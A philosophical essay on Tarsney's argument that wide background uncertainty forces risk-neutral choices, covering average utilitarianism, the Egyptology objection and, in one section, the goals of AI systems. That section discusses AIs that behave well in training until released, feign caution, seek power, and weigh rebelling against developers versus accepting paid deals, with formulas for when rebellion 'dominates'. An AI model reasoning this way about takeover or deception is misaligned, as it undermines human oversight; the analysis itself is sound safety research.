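Tarsney argues that these people have nearly all of the utilitarian's background uncertainty. He assumes that the different considerations can be summed, and that everything except total welfare depends only on the present choice. The background is then the agent's uncertainty about total welfare, which he estimated to have a dispersion of at least 10⁹ lives. An ordinary promise would have to matter as much as hundreds of millions of lives to rival it, and he thinks that only the most extreme moral views give ordinary duties nearly that much weight. An agent who is also unsure how many promises she has broken has more background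 uncertainty, and if this extra uncertainty is independent of her choice, it cannot undo dominance.

### How little weight on the total is enough

Suppose Bob has a mixed goal of this kind, counting a happy year of his own life as 1 and a happy year of anyone else's as w. He faces Methuselah's choice about his own life, between 100 years for certain and a 10% chance of 1,500, and he knows how his life will go apart from this choice. His uncertainty about everyone else's happy years has a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10,000 years, or 10,000w when measured in his own years.

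The gamble dominates only if this scale is at least about 1,582, so the weight w that Bob gives strangers must be at least about 0.16. If he gives them less, he may take the sure 100 years.

A scale of 10,000 years is tiny for the whole world. With Tarsney's figure of 10⁹ lives, of 40 happy years each, the threshold for w drops to about one in 18 million. Bob could care 18 million times as much about a year of his own life as about a year of a stranger's and still have to take the gamble.

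If the years at stake belong to strangers, the gamble dominates for any w above zero, because w multiplies the payoffs and the background alike.

Now suppose that the years go to strangers and that Bob can keep a promise only if he chooses the sure option. Let the promise be worth as much to him as d happy years for strangers, so that the sure option is worth 100 + d. With the background scale at 10,000 years, there are three cases:

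- If d is below about 40, the gamble dominates and Bob must break the promise.
- If d is above about 61, the sure option dominates and he must keep it.
- If d is in between, neither option dominates and he may do either.

With a scale of 100,000 years, the middle range shrinks to between 49 and 51. The gamble's advantage in expected value is 50 years, so with a wide background, Bob's choice depends almost entirely on whether the promise is worth more or less than 50 years. He still has to decide how much it is worth, and people who disagree about d can reach opposite conclusions however uncertain they are about the universe.

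### Putting different reasons on one scale

These calculations need a fixed exchange rate between promises and happy years. One of Tarsney's conditions for an additive scale is that no payoff is infinitely better than another. An agent who would not break a promise for any amount of good violates this condition. For her, an option that is less likely to keep the promise can never dominate, however wide the background uncertainty is. The total amount of good matters only when her options are equally likely to keep the promise, and then the earlier results apply to her.

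Some duties are hard to value numerically for other reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who thinks we have a duty not to create bad lives but no duty to create good ones, and who does not know whether a possible child's life would be good or bad. Bob's method would require her to put a number on a good life, and it is unclear what the number should be.

The exchange rate must also stay the same no matter how good the rest of the world is. Suppose Bob values the total T at arctan(T/100), the bounded function from Methuselah's case, and adds 0.1 for keeping his promise. With no background, 100 years for strangers are worth 0.785 to him, so he breaks the promise to provide them. With a Laplace background centred on zero and a scale of 10,000 years, they are worth 0.015 on average, so he keeps the promise.

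Bounding the total did not matter for Methuselah, who cared only about the total, because it left the order of his outcomes unchanged. It does change the order of Bob's outcomes, because only one part of what he values is bounded. A wide background then makes the total less important in his decisions, the opposite of its effect when the considerations simply add up.

### Average welfare

According to average utilitarianism, what matters is how well off people are on average. This view is not additive, because the value of an extra life depends on the lives that already exist.

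Suppose the background contains N lives with an average welfare of a. Their total welfare is N·a. If an option adds n lives with total welfare s, the new average is (N·a + s)/(N + n), so the change is

(N·a + s)/(N + n) − a = (s − n·a)/(N + n).

Each new life therefore counts for its own welfare minus a. If n is zero, s is the welfare that the option adds to existing lives.

If N is much larger than n, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the options are ranked by s − n·a. For a known a, this is a sum over lives. It gives the same ranking as critical-level utilitarianism, an additive view on which a new life makes the world better only if its welfare is above a fixed level, here a.

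Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, illustrate why the size of the background matters. In their example, ten billion people have a welfare of 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create some number of new people with a welfare of 1.5. If nobody else exists, an average utilitarian raises the existing people, however many new people we could create, because adding people at 1.5 can never bring the average above 1.5.

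If the background population has an average welfare of zero and more than about 3.3 billion lives, a large enough number of new people is better. With the 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals that Tarsney and Thomas use as a low estimate of Earth's past population, about 6.7 billion new people are enough, the same number at which a total utilitarian would switch.

The value of a can matter just as much. If we add ten miserable lives with a welfare of −5 each, s − n·a is −50 when a is 0 and −60 when a is 1. If we instead add a hundred modestly good lives with a welfare of 0.2 each, it is 20 when a is 0 and −80 when a is 1. So in a large world where a is 1, an average utilitarian would rather add the miserable lives. Tarsney and Thomas find this nearly as hard to accept as the conclusions that average utilitarianism is meant to avoid.

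### Which views become additive in a large world

Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for several other views. They say that a view converges with an additive one if, whenever the additive view prefers one option to another, the other view does too once the background is large enough. In most cases they also prove that the two views come to agree on how much better the preferred option is.

| View | What it values | What it converges with | Condition |
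|---|---|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | Average welfare | Critical-level utilitarianism, with the background average as the critical level | The background average stays fixed as the background grows |
| Variable value views | Average welfare times a factor that rises with population but levels off | The same | The same |
| Two-factor egalitarianism | Total or average welfare minus a penalty for inequality | An additive view, usually one that gives priority to the worse off | The proportion of lives at each welfare level stays fixed, and the penalty varies smoothly with it |
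| Bounded rank discounting | A sum in which better-off people count for less, but never less than some minimum | Total utilitarianism | Nobody affected is worse off than the worst-off in the background |
| Geometric rank discounting | A sum in which each person's weight is a fixed fraction of the weight of the next worse-off person | No additive view that always counts a gain in someone's welfare as an improvement | None |

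With a large background population, an egalitarian can weight changes in a person's welfare by that person's own welfare level alone, because a few people can hardly change the overall distribution. Suppose half the background has a welfare of 0 and half has 10, and the inequality penalty per person is a quarter of the average gap between two people. Raising someone who is below 0 brings them closer to everyone else, so by Tarsney and Thomas's formula each unit of welfare counts 1.5. A unit counts 1 for someone between 0 and 10, and 0.5 for someone above 10.

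Geometric rank discounting behaves very differently. If the discount is 1% per rank, the worst-off person's welfare is multiplied by 0.99, the next by 0.99², and so on. If everyone in the background is at 100, adding two people at 99 is better on this view than adding one at 98 and one at 1,000 once the background has at least 1,135 people. The person at 1,000 then ranks so high that their extra 900 units get almost no weight.

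The limit of this view is a ranking that always puts the worse off first and considers better-off people only to break ties. The preprint *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) gives this ranking's critical level as the highest welfare in the background, for options whose welfare levels lie within the background's range. The ranking is still separable, meaning that lives that are the same under every option do not affect it. But it cannot be expressed by giving each life a number and adding the numbers up, so an agent choosing between gambles has no expected total to maximise.

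The size of the background needed depends on the stakes. Tarsney and Thomas consider a generation of 10¹⁰ people with an average welfare of 1, facing a 50% risk of a catastrophe that would prevent 10¹⁷ future lives with a welfare of 2. They calculate how much welfare a generation that maximises expected average welfare should give up for a small reduction in the risk. The table applies their results to a reduction of one in a billion, with a background average of zero.

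| Background lives | Average welfare worth giving up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000000002 |
| 10¹³ | 0.000004 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.02 |
| Any number, on the critical-level view | 0.02 |

Their estimate for past mammals is 10¹³ when each counts in proportion to its lifespan and number of cortical neurons. This is a thousand times the present human population but small compared with the 10¹⁷ future lives, so the average view is still far from additive. The average view nearly matches the critical-level view only when the background is also much larger than the future population.

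### When the background average is unknown

Tarsney and Thomas hold the background average, or the whole distribution, fixed as the population grows, but an agent with background uncertainty usually doesn't know either. Convergence therefore doesn't show that Tarsney's dominance results apply to all the views that become additive.

Tarsney and Thomas think the background might consist mainly of small animals, whose average welfare is probably close to zero and may well be negative, or of advanced alien civilisations, whose average welfare could be very high or very low.

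For an agent who values the average, the background payoff is a, and the simple payoff is (s − n·a)/(N + n). The simple payoff depends on both a and N, so it is no longer independent of the background payoff. This matters little if every option leads to the same number of lives. For a known N, the option with the larger total, N·a + s, then has the higher average, so the agent ranks outcomes exactly as someone who values the total would.

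If she is unsure about N too, her goal is no longer additive, but a gamble that dominates for every possible N still dominates overall. Additivity is therefore sufficient for Tarsney's results but not necessary. Suppose she cares about the average welfare of all past humans. N·a is then the total welfare in human history, and we can give it the same dispersion as before, about 10⁹ lives. With a Laplace distribution, she must prefer a 1% chance of saving 1,100 people to saving 10 for certain, just as the donor who values the total must. (This treats saving someone as improving a life that already exists, and ignores any children they may have.)

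However, large tails are harder to justify for an average than for a total. Tarsney derived them for the total partly from the possibility that the universe is enormous, but the average cannot fall below the welfare of the worst possible life, however many lives there are. If there is a worst possible life, then for any known N a sure benefit raises the lowest possible average, so the gamble cannot strictly dominate.

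Options that lead to different numbers of lives are a more serious problem. Suppose the agent can either add ten people, each with a welfare of 5, or do nothing. Adding them moves the average towards 5, which raises the chance of reaching any average below 5 and lowers the chance of reaching any above it. If the starting average a might be on either side of 5, neither option dominates, and no amount of dispersion or tail weight can change that. For an agent that values total welfare, adding the ten people always dominates.

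Learning the exact value of *a* would not restore the result. She would then rank outcomes almost as a critical-level utilitarian does, but her background payoff would be certain. In Methuselah's choice on behalf of existing people, the gamble would have a 0.9 probability of leaving the average unchanged, while the sure thing would raise it. Neither option would dominate the other, even if she had no idea how many lives there were.

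Maximising the expected average gives her a ranking, but it may differ from the one she would get by using her best estimate of a. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the background has 10¹³ lives with an average of 0 and that it has 10²⁰ lives with an average of 2. Her best estimate of a is 1, so a critical-level utilitarian who used that figure would not add a life with a welfare of 0.5. But adding the life raises the average in the small world about 3.3 million times as much as it lowers the average in the large one, so it raises the expected average.

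Preventing extinction is like adding the ten people, but on a vast scale. If an agent values the average and knows that the background is large and its average is well below the welfare of future people, she has a strong reason to prevent extinction. But if she thinks the background average may be higher than their welfare, preventing extinction lowers her chance of reaching the best averages, so dominance does not require it, even when she would sacrifice nothing.

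## The goals of AI systems

An AI system's goals are harder to identify than a person's because people use the word "goal" for three different things. The training score is the number developers use to adjust the system while it learns. The acquired goal is what the trained system acts to bring about. The operator's goal is what the person or company running the system wants.

Suppose a company seeking profit trains a coding agent by giving each program a score of 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. The trained agent may aim to pass tests, write working software, please whoever reads its reports, or bring about something nobody intended. All of these goals can produce the same behaviour during training, so a high score isn't enough to tell which one the agent has acquired.

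An AI system's background uncertainty depends on the goal it acquires in training. An agent that acts only to pass its tests has none, however uncertain the company's profits are. If training on the same tests happened to produce an agent that values the total good, that agent would have as much background uncertainty as Tarsney's utilitarian.

### Five kinds of system

The table applies the earlier results to five goals that an AI system might acquire. Its entries are inferred from the theory, and no experiment has confirmed that a real system has exactly one of these goals.

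| System and acquired goal | Background | Width relative to the stakes | Does dominance limit caution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent: pass this test | None | Zero | No, but with two outcomes caution makes no difference |
| Reinforcement learner: the return of one episode | Rewards already earned but not yet seen | Usually narrow | Rarely |
| Trading agent: the firm's profit | Profit from the rest of the firm | Wide for a single trade | Yes, for small trades |
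| Assistant: its user's interests plus some weight on everyone's welfare | Everyone else's welfare | Extremely wide | Yes, in nearly every choice |
| System that values some quantity without limit | The amount of it elsewhere in the universe | Unknown | Only if the total has no lowest value |

Few real training scores are purely pass or fail. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from a research organisation, points out that developers often subtract a penalty for long answers. Suppose a short answer passes 80% of the time, and a long one passes 90% of the time but loses 0.08 points for its length. The long answer has the higher average score, 0.82 to 0.80, but only the short one can score 1 and only the long one can score below 0, so neither dominates. The agent has no background uncertainty, so its attitude to risk can decide the choice.

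A reinforcement learner learns from rewards for its actions, and its return is the sum of the rewards in one run of the task (an episode). Standard training favours a higher average return. A learner that acquires exactly this goal is already risk-neutral, so it has no caution for dominance to limit. A learner that became cautious about its return would seldom have much background, because it often knows the rewards it has already received, and the later ones depend on what it does now. A delivery robot that learns its customers' ratings only at the end of the day does have a background in the afternoon, namely the morning's unknown total. But if each rating is between 0 and 5, that total has a lowest value, so a sure benefit can never be strictly dominated.

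For the trading agent, suppose the rest of the firm's profit has a Laplace distribution with a scale of $1 million. Then, for any sure gain up to about $63,000, a 10% chance of 15 times that amount dominates the sure gain. If the agent's goal covers only its own trades, its background uncertainty comes only from its other trades and may be much narrower.

The assistant's background uncertainty is so wide that it can affect choices even if the assistant gives strangers' welfare only a tiny weight. Suppose it can save its user one hour for certain or take a 10% chance of saving 15 hours. With Tarsney's dispersion of 10⁹ lives and 40 happy years per life, the gamble dominates if the assistant gives a stranger's happy hour more than about one 16-trillionth of the weight it gives its user's. This assumes that the assistant trades off the two at a fixed rate. If it would never disobey an instruction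 for any amount of good, the weighted total matters only when it chooses among options that follow its instructions.

A common example of the last kind of system is one that values only paperclips. Their number cannot fall below zero, so no gamble that might produce none can strictly dominate one paperclip for certain. In one of its examples, Forethought instead uses the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones as the score. This score has no obvious lowest value, so background uncertainty with large tails could limit the system's caution. The width of that uncertainty would depend on what the system believes about paperclip production on other planets.

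### Randomness that depends on the action

An uncertain environment does not by itself give an agent a background. The uncertainty must be the same whichever option the agent chooses.

Suppose the trading agent can either collect a sure $100 or buy a contract that pays $1,500 with probability 0.1. The firm already owns shares whose change in value has a Laplace distribution with a scale of $10,000. The firm bears this risk whichever option the agent chooses, so if the agent's goal is the firm's profit, the risk is background and buying the contract dominates.

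Now suppose the firm owns no shares, and the contract comes with a block of them. The agent can avoid the price risk by taking the $100, so the risk is part of the simple payoff of buying. Buying still has the higher expected value but has a 49.8% chance of leaving the firm with less than $100. Neither option dominates, and a cautious agent may take the sure payment.

### Copies and their operator

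Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of the same agent, each with one job, and each copy can earn $10 for certain or take a 10% chance of earning $150. A copy whose goal covers only its own job has no background uncertainty and may take the $10.

For the company, however, the gamble dominates the sure option in any single job if the rest of its profit has a Laplace distribution with a scale above about $158. Few companies could predict their profits that closely. If every copy takes the sure option, the company earns $100,000. If every copy gambles and the results are independent, it earns $150,000 on average, and the chance of earning less than $100,000 is below one in 10²⁹. So 10,000 copies can each choose reasonably given their own goals and together cost the company about $50,000.

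Independence is a strong assumption for copies, because they share the same weights (the numbers learned in training) and may all make the same mistake. If all the gambles succeed or fail together, the company is effectively choosing between $100,000 for certain and a 10% chance of $1.5 million. Its background scale would have to be about $1.58 million for the gamble to dominate.

The copies' goals may extend beyond their own jobs. Forethought considers two extremes, in which a copy values other copies' resources either as much as its own or not at all. If it values them as much as its own, the other copies' uncertain earnings are part of its background. But the copies' choices are probably not independent, since one copy's choice is strong evidence of what the others will do.

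An operator can also change the incentives. Forethought compares this with hedge funds, whose traders are mostly cautious about their own wealth. The funds set salaries and bonuses so that these traders are still nearly risk-neutral with the fund's money.

### What tests of language models have found

Since the goal an AI system acquires matters, it would help to measure it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to do this for 23 language models in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They repeatedly showed each model pairs of these descriptions and asked which implied state of the world it would prefer. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, so that a bigger gap between two outcomes' utilities meant the model chose between them more consistently.

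The larger models had more consistent preferences. The largest ones preferred x to y, y to z and z to x in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. Their utility for a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its prizes. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

Even a very cautious agent can maximise expected utility, so these results don't show that the models were risk-neutral about lives or money. The shape of the utilities is more informative. For quantities such as the number of lives saved, N, Mazeika and colleagues found that a curve of the form a·ln(N) + b often fitted well. On this curve, going from 10 lives to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. An agent that valued the total number of people alive, about 8 billion, would normally value the second step about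 ten times as much as the first, because a smooth utility function of such a large total is almost linear across a change of a thousand lives. The models therefore seem to have responded to the number in the question rather than to a world total. This inference is weak, however, because the utilities mostly reflect how reliably a model chose between sure outcomes, not how it would gamble with lives.

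The models were not impartial either. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

A model may express preferences about the world without acting on them during a task. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first fitted utilities to the models' choices, and these predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that if the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of three other models compared the submissions without seeing the promise.

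The work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance, and was reliably better in none of the 28 combinations of model and task. Urging the models to try hard raised the win rate to 76.8% and made a reliable difference in 25 combinations. Work that would fund harmful causes did worse, winning only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no outcome attached. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so this may reflect a learned aversion to certain topics. The experiment measured only the quality of writing, so a model might still act on its preferences when choosing actions.

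*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) measured attitudes to risk more directly. It gave six models and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone, assigning priorities to patients and allocating investments. Each model first rated how risky the situation was and then chose an action on a five-point scale, which separated its perception of risk from its willingness to take it. Five of the six models ranked in the same order, from most to least cautious, in all three tasks. The exception was Grok 4, which was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and investments. The models also differed from one another less than the people did.

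In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that two models were more risk-averse than human participants in lottery choices. But they were testing whether models could reproduce human answers, so the results may show how a model portrays people. The models' answers also differed more from the human ones with Chinese prompts than with English ones.

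The wording of a prompt can matter even more. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated an earlier study's test with trolley problems, which ask whether to sacrifice one person to save several. It tested four OpenAI models, including the version of GPT-4o from the earlier study, and varied the prompt. It reports that these changes had effects of 69 to 100 percentage points, and it treats the existence of a stable moral disposition as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

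None of these experiments varied the background. To do so, a researcher could offer a model a choice between a sure benefit and a gamble, first alone and then alongside a large, uncertain amount of the same good that the choice doesn't affect. Rabin and Weizsäcker's paired decisions would also work. If the model's answer never changed, it might have no background, or it might have one and ignore it, as most of their human participants did. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to add up the totals for the model and see what it chooses.

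### Whether useful AI will have narrow goals

Developers have commercial reasons to prefer agents with limited goals. A customer who asks for a spreadsheet does not want the agent to work on famine relief instead. For this reason, Forethought thinks AI companies are unlikely to aim for unconstrained welfare maximisation. It says they currently aim for something closer to following instructions within constraints. A system with a narrow goal can still be capable. Chess programs play far better than any human, though nothing outside the board affects their moves.

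But developers may not get the goal they aim for. According to what safety researchers call the counting argument, very few goals amount to following instructions, while a vast number of others would produce equally good behaviour in training. For example, a system that understood its situation and wanted as many paperclips as possible in the long run would have reason to behave well until its developers released it. Forethought notes that there are reasons to doubt such arguments. It also notes that tasks such as running a business or making scientific discoveries seem to require some interest in what happens beyond the immediate future, which makes purely short-term goals harder to preserve.

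An agent with a narrow goal may still act on a large scale, because money and influence help with almost any goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that this claim contains some truth but may predict little, because one often can't tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its final goals. He finds it more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. But seeking power does not by itself give an agent background uncertainty. A security system whose only goal is that nobody ever robs a certain museum might try to control the whole city, but it would have no uncertainty about value elsewhere, because it places no value there.

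*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that agents have several goals and won't always pursue one at the expense of all the others. Having several goals may make an AI system less ruthless, but a small fixed weight on the total good would still give it wide background uncertainty.

### Training AI to be cautious about resources

As a safeguard, Forethought proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing time, whatever else they value. Rebelling against its developers could fail, so a risk-averse system with bad goals might prefer a small payment that it was more likely to receive.

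Forethought suggests the exponential utility function 1 − exp(−0.01w), where w is the system's wealth in dollars. Suppose the system thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the universe, and that humans have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay it. An offer of about $394 is then enough to make it cooperate, because it thinks humans are more likely to keep the promise than the rebellion is to succeed, and its utility at $394 is already close to its maximum.

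Another advantage of the exponential function is that an agent using it ignores any independent background as long as its expected utility is finite, so trainers don't need to know how much money the system expects to receive or whether it counts other copies' resources as its own. Forethought notes that only exponential and risk-neutral agents have this property.

The prospect of many repeated gambles also need not persuade an agent with this function to take each one. Such an agent prefers a certain $40 to a 50% chance of $100. Offered this choice 10,000 times, it would take the certain $400,000, even though the gambles would bring in about $500,000 and the chance that they would bring in less than $400,000 is below one in 10⁸⁶. Forethought says that these preferences seem unwise to humans but sees no reason why a system that had them would abandon them.

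Early experiments suggest that training can produce this kind of caution, at least in test questions. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four models to behave like their written description of an agent with an exponential utility function over resources. Although the models had never seen the test's format during training, they did about as well as models trained directly on it, and two of the four did better than those models on unfamiliar kinds of questions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* examines whether Qwen3-8B, a small model trained to be cautious at low stakes, remains cautious at astronomically high ones. Forethought, which cites this work as its own initial experiments, reports that the caution carries over substantially but imperfectly.

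A related proposal, *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, recommends satisfying an AI system's unintended desires when they are easy to satisfy, so that the system can concentrate on genuinely helping. Critics in an online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* doubt that caution would generalise to a badly misaligned system. They also worry that such a system might become too cautious to accept any deal. Defenders reply that the caution concerns only the system's own resources and would be a failsafe, with good goals still the main aim.

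### Whether the caution would survive a wide background

If the system values only its own wealth, and this wealth cannot fall below some level, its expected utility stays finite and it remains cautious, however uncertain its other income is.

The result is different if the system values a total across the world that may be arbitrarily bad. Suppose each dollar buys one unit of this total, and the background has a Laplace distribution with scale r, measured in dollars. Let p be the chance that the system receives the promised payment if it cooperates, and q the smaller chance that a rebellion succeeds and wins an enormous prize. Rebellion multiplies the chance of falling short of any very low total by 1 − q. Cooperation multiplies it by 1 − p + p·exp(−x/r), where x is the payment. Comparing the two shows that rebellion dominates unless

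x > r·ln(p / (p − q)).

This is Forethought's formula for the payment that is enough no matter how large the prize is, with r replacing the $100 implied by its utility function. The table gives the smallest payment that keeps rebellion from dominating.

| Background scale r | p = 51%, q = 50% | p = 90%, q = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $393 | $12 |
| $10,000 | $39,300 | $1,180 |
| $1 billion | $3.9 billion | $118 million |

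Even these payments make cooperation permissible, not required. If the payments are lower, every agent that prefers a larger total and has a finite expected utility must rebel, however cautious it is. As in Methuselah's case, the exponential function stops ranking the options once the background uncertainty is wide enough, which here happens when r reaches $100.

The background here includes only what a successful rebellion would leave unchanged, such as the past and regions of space the system could never reach. Forethought considers a different uncertainty: spending even a small payment has unpredictable long-run effects, which a successful takeover would prevent. Those effects depend on the outcome, so they are not background. In Forethought's example, they raise the payment needed only from 392.95 to 393.18 paperclips' worth of resources, provided expected utility is finite.

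Training might discourage goals with a wide background. Forethought argues that making a system risk-averse about resources limits its final values to those that would make such caution rational. If the background is Laplace and r is above about $122, no increasing utility function over a world total with finite expectations favours the sure $40 over the even chance of $100. A rational system that kept choosing the $40 would therefore need some other goal, perhaps one about its own wealth or effect.

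But training could also produce a system that values the world total and has learned to judge each offer by itself. Its choices would look the same in training, and Rabin and Weizsäcker found that this habit is least likely to show up as contradictory choices when preferences are exponential. Such a system might abandon its caution if it began to add up the totals. A system that only pretended to be cautious would also be hard to distinguish from one that really was. Dhoot and colleagues and the Qwen3-8B experiments tested unfamiliar formats and larger stakes but not an added background, so which of these systems training would produce remains a matter of inference.

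## The objection that distant value should not matter

Tarsney's results have a consequence that he admits is counterintuitive. Whether you must take a risk to save lives can depend on how uncertain you are about the welfare of beings in distant galaxies, whom you will never meet and can never affect. One could take this as a reason to reject the results. The argument for doing so has three premises:

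1. Value that no option affects is no reason for or against any option.
2. If something is no reason for or against any option, uncertainty about it cannot change what an agent must do.
3. If Tarsney is right, uncertainty about distant value does change what some agents must do.

The objection rests on separability, the principle that what is the same under every option should not affect how an agent ranks the options. If the objection is right, Tarsney is wrong. Nobody disputes his mathematics, so the objector has to reject either the rule against choosing dominated options or the assumption that distant value belongs in anyone's payoff.

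### The ancient Egyptians

An older form of the complaint comes from population ethics. Under average utilitarianism, a new life makes the world better only if it raises the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. Suppose a couple's child would have a welfare of 6, and the average for everyone else is 5.9 if the ancient Egyptians had hard lives and 6.1 if they had pleasant ones. Having the child makes the world better in the first case and worse in the second, so the couple would have to find out how the ancient Egyptians lived before deciding. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* traces this objection to McMahan in 1981 and Parfit in 1984.

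Someone who values the total good avoids this problem, because the child adds 6 whatever happened in Egypt. Wilkinson points out that if unaffected events never change which of two outcomes is better, then, given some further assumptions about welfare, the value of a world must be a sum over the lives in it. The Egyptology objection therefore supports valuing the total good, which is the goal that gives an agent the widest background uncertainty.

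Unlike the average utilitarian couple, Tarsney's agents also don't need to know how well the Egyptians lived. They value the total and avoid dominated options, so only their uncertainty about the Egyptians' welfare matters to their choice.

Wilkinson extends the Egyptology objection from outcomes to risky options. He assumes that adding the same independent background to two options never changes which is better, and he reasons as follows:

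1. Take any sure benefit and any gamble with a higher expected value.
2. By Tarsney's theorem, there is some background uncertainty under which the gamble dominates.
3. With that background, the gamble is therefore better.
4. The background is independent and the same for both options, so removing it cannot change which is better. The gamble is better even if nothing else exists.

He concludes that agents should almost always rank options by expected value. This includes what he calls fanaticism, the view that for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, however tiny, there is a prize so large that a chance of winning it with that probability is better than the sure benefit. He grants that this is hard to believe, but finds it harder to believe that events on the Nile thousands of years ago should affect choices made today.

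So an agent who values the total good cannot accept all of the following:

- It is never permissible to choose a dominated option.
- An independent background never changes which option is better.
- If nothing else is at stake, a cautious agent may prefer 100 happy years for certain to a 10% chance of 1,500.

Tarsney gives up the claim about backgrounds, and Wilkinson gives up the permission to be cautious. Ben, the donor who cared only about the difference he made, can keep both, but he may then choose an option that is dominated when judged by the world's total value.

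### Methuselah's box

Tarsney defends his answer by further supposing that Methuselah is the only sentient being there will ever be, that his life so far has been neither good nor bad, and that he will never make another choice. Tarsney thinks it is obvious that Methuselah may then take either the sure 100 years or the gamble.

Now suppose that after Methuselah chooses, a magic box will draw a random number from a Laplace distribution centred on zero, with a scale of 10,000. He will receive that many extra happy years, or unhappy ones if the number is negative. Happy and unhappy years cancel before he lives them, so if he wins the 1,500 years and the box draws −2,000, he has 500 unhappy years.

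With the box, the gamble dominates, and Tarsney argues that the reason is easy to see. Without the box, Methuselah could say that the sure thing at least guaranteed him 100 happy years. The box removes that guarantee, and the gamble now gives him a better chance of reaching 100 years or any other total he might worry about.

This answers the premise about uncertainty. Methuselah's reason for playing safe was a claim about his total, and his uncertainty about the number in the box makes that claim false. The uncertainty defeats his argument for playing safe even though the number favours neither option and he does not gamble for the sake of anything in the box.

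More ordinary cases work the same way. The exam student in an earlier section had already handed in her first paper and could no longer change its mark. Yet nobody would find it odd that her uncertainty about that mark affects which question she should try next if she wants to pass.

### From one person's years to the welfare of strangers

Methuselah's box contains years of his own life, though, not the lives of other people in distant galaxies. Tarsney's utilitarian, Alice, has the same payoffs and uncertainty as Methuselah, but hers concern welfare anywhere in the universe. He argues that her case matches Methuselah's in every relevant respect, because a utilitarian does not care whose welfare it is or where it occurs. This seems right for Alice.

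Tarsney then extends the argument to anyone whose reasons add up to a single measure, which he calls choiceworthiness. For any degree of choiceworthiness, the gamble is more likely to be at least that choiceworthy. He says this requires only that choiceworthiness is interchangeable with itself, which is trivially true.

One may think that the reasons to donate come from the people the donation helps, and that a happy planet a billion light years away does not make the donation any more choiceworthy. Counting the planet can change which options dominate. Although the planet adds the same amount to every option in any given state of the world, that amount differs between states, and dominance compares payoffs across states. So Tarsney's argument works only for people who measure an act by the world that results from it.

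Someone who cares only about her own life can therefore refuse the step from Methuselah to Alice, because she has no reason to include the planet, although the rest of her life may itself be a box. Someone like Ben, who measures each option against doing nothing, can also refuse, and accepts the drawbacks described earlier.

Others may refuse to count distant value because they think that one person's happiness cannot make up for another's misery. Methuselah's good years can make up for his bad ones because both belong to the same life, but a stranger's happiness in another galaxy does nothing for a sick child here. Suppose someone ranks one world above another only if it is at least as good both nearby and far away, and better in one of the two. The sure option is certain to give the people nearby at least 100 more years, while the gamble has only a 10% chance of doing so, whatever happens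 elsewhere. For this person, the gamble therefore does not dominate the sure option, however uncertain they are about other galaxies.

Dominance needs care when some outcomes cannot be ranked. Russell's *Fixing Stochastic Dominance* gives the example of Inga, who wants good coffee and a quiet place to write and cannot rank one above the other. One café has a 2/3 chance of offering both and a 1/3 chance of being closed, which would ruin her day. The other has a 1/3 chance of offering both, a 1/3 chance of offering only coffee and a 1/3 chance of offering only quiet.

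The café that may be closed passes the usual test for dominance because, for any given outcome, it is at least as likely as the other café to produce something at least as good. The chance of good coffee, for instance, is 2/3 at each. But Inga can sensibly avoid the café that may be closed, because the other is certain to give her at least one of the things she wants. Russell therefore compares the chances of getting an outcome in any set that includes everything better than its members, such as "coffee or quiet or both". When all outcomes can be ranked on a single numerical scale, his test and the usual one agree.

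A person can't refuse in this way just by giving strangers much less weight. In the earlier example, someone who cared 18 million times as much about a year of his own life as about a year of a stranger's still had to take Methuselah's gamble. He could avoid it only by refusing to trade at any exchange rate or by not counting strangers at all.

### Three limits on the dependence

Distant facts can't push a choice in every direction, at least for an agent who only has to avoid dominated options. The objection would be most worrying if they could.

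Shifting the whole background up or down does not change how the options compare. Suppose Alice raises her central estimate of the world's total by a trillion happy years and keeps the same spread around it. Each option now has the same chance of reaching a given total as it previously had of reaching a total a trillion lower. If the gamble was more likely than the alternative to reach every total before, it still is. Only the spread and shape of her uncertainty matter, so she doesn't need to know whether the Egyptians were happy.

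**A background never makes an option with a lower expected value dominate.** Tarsney takes this result from Pomatto and colleagues, and Methuselah's choice shows why it holds. Without the box, the sure thing is 90 percentage points more likely to reach each level from 0 up to 100 years, an advantage of 0.9 × 100 = 90 years. The gamble is 10 points more likely to reach each level from 100 up to 1,500, an advantage of 0.1 × 1,400 = 140 years. The difference, 50 years, is the gamble's advantage in expected value.

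Adding the box spreads these gains and losses over many more levels, but their sum remains 50 years in the gamble's favour. To be ahead at every level, the sure thing would need the sum to be in its favour, and no background can make it so. Because the argument uses only differences between the two options, it holds even for a Cauchy background, which has no average. So uncertainty about other galaxies can never oblige anyone to buy a lottery ticket that is worth less on average than its price.

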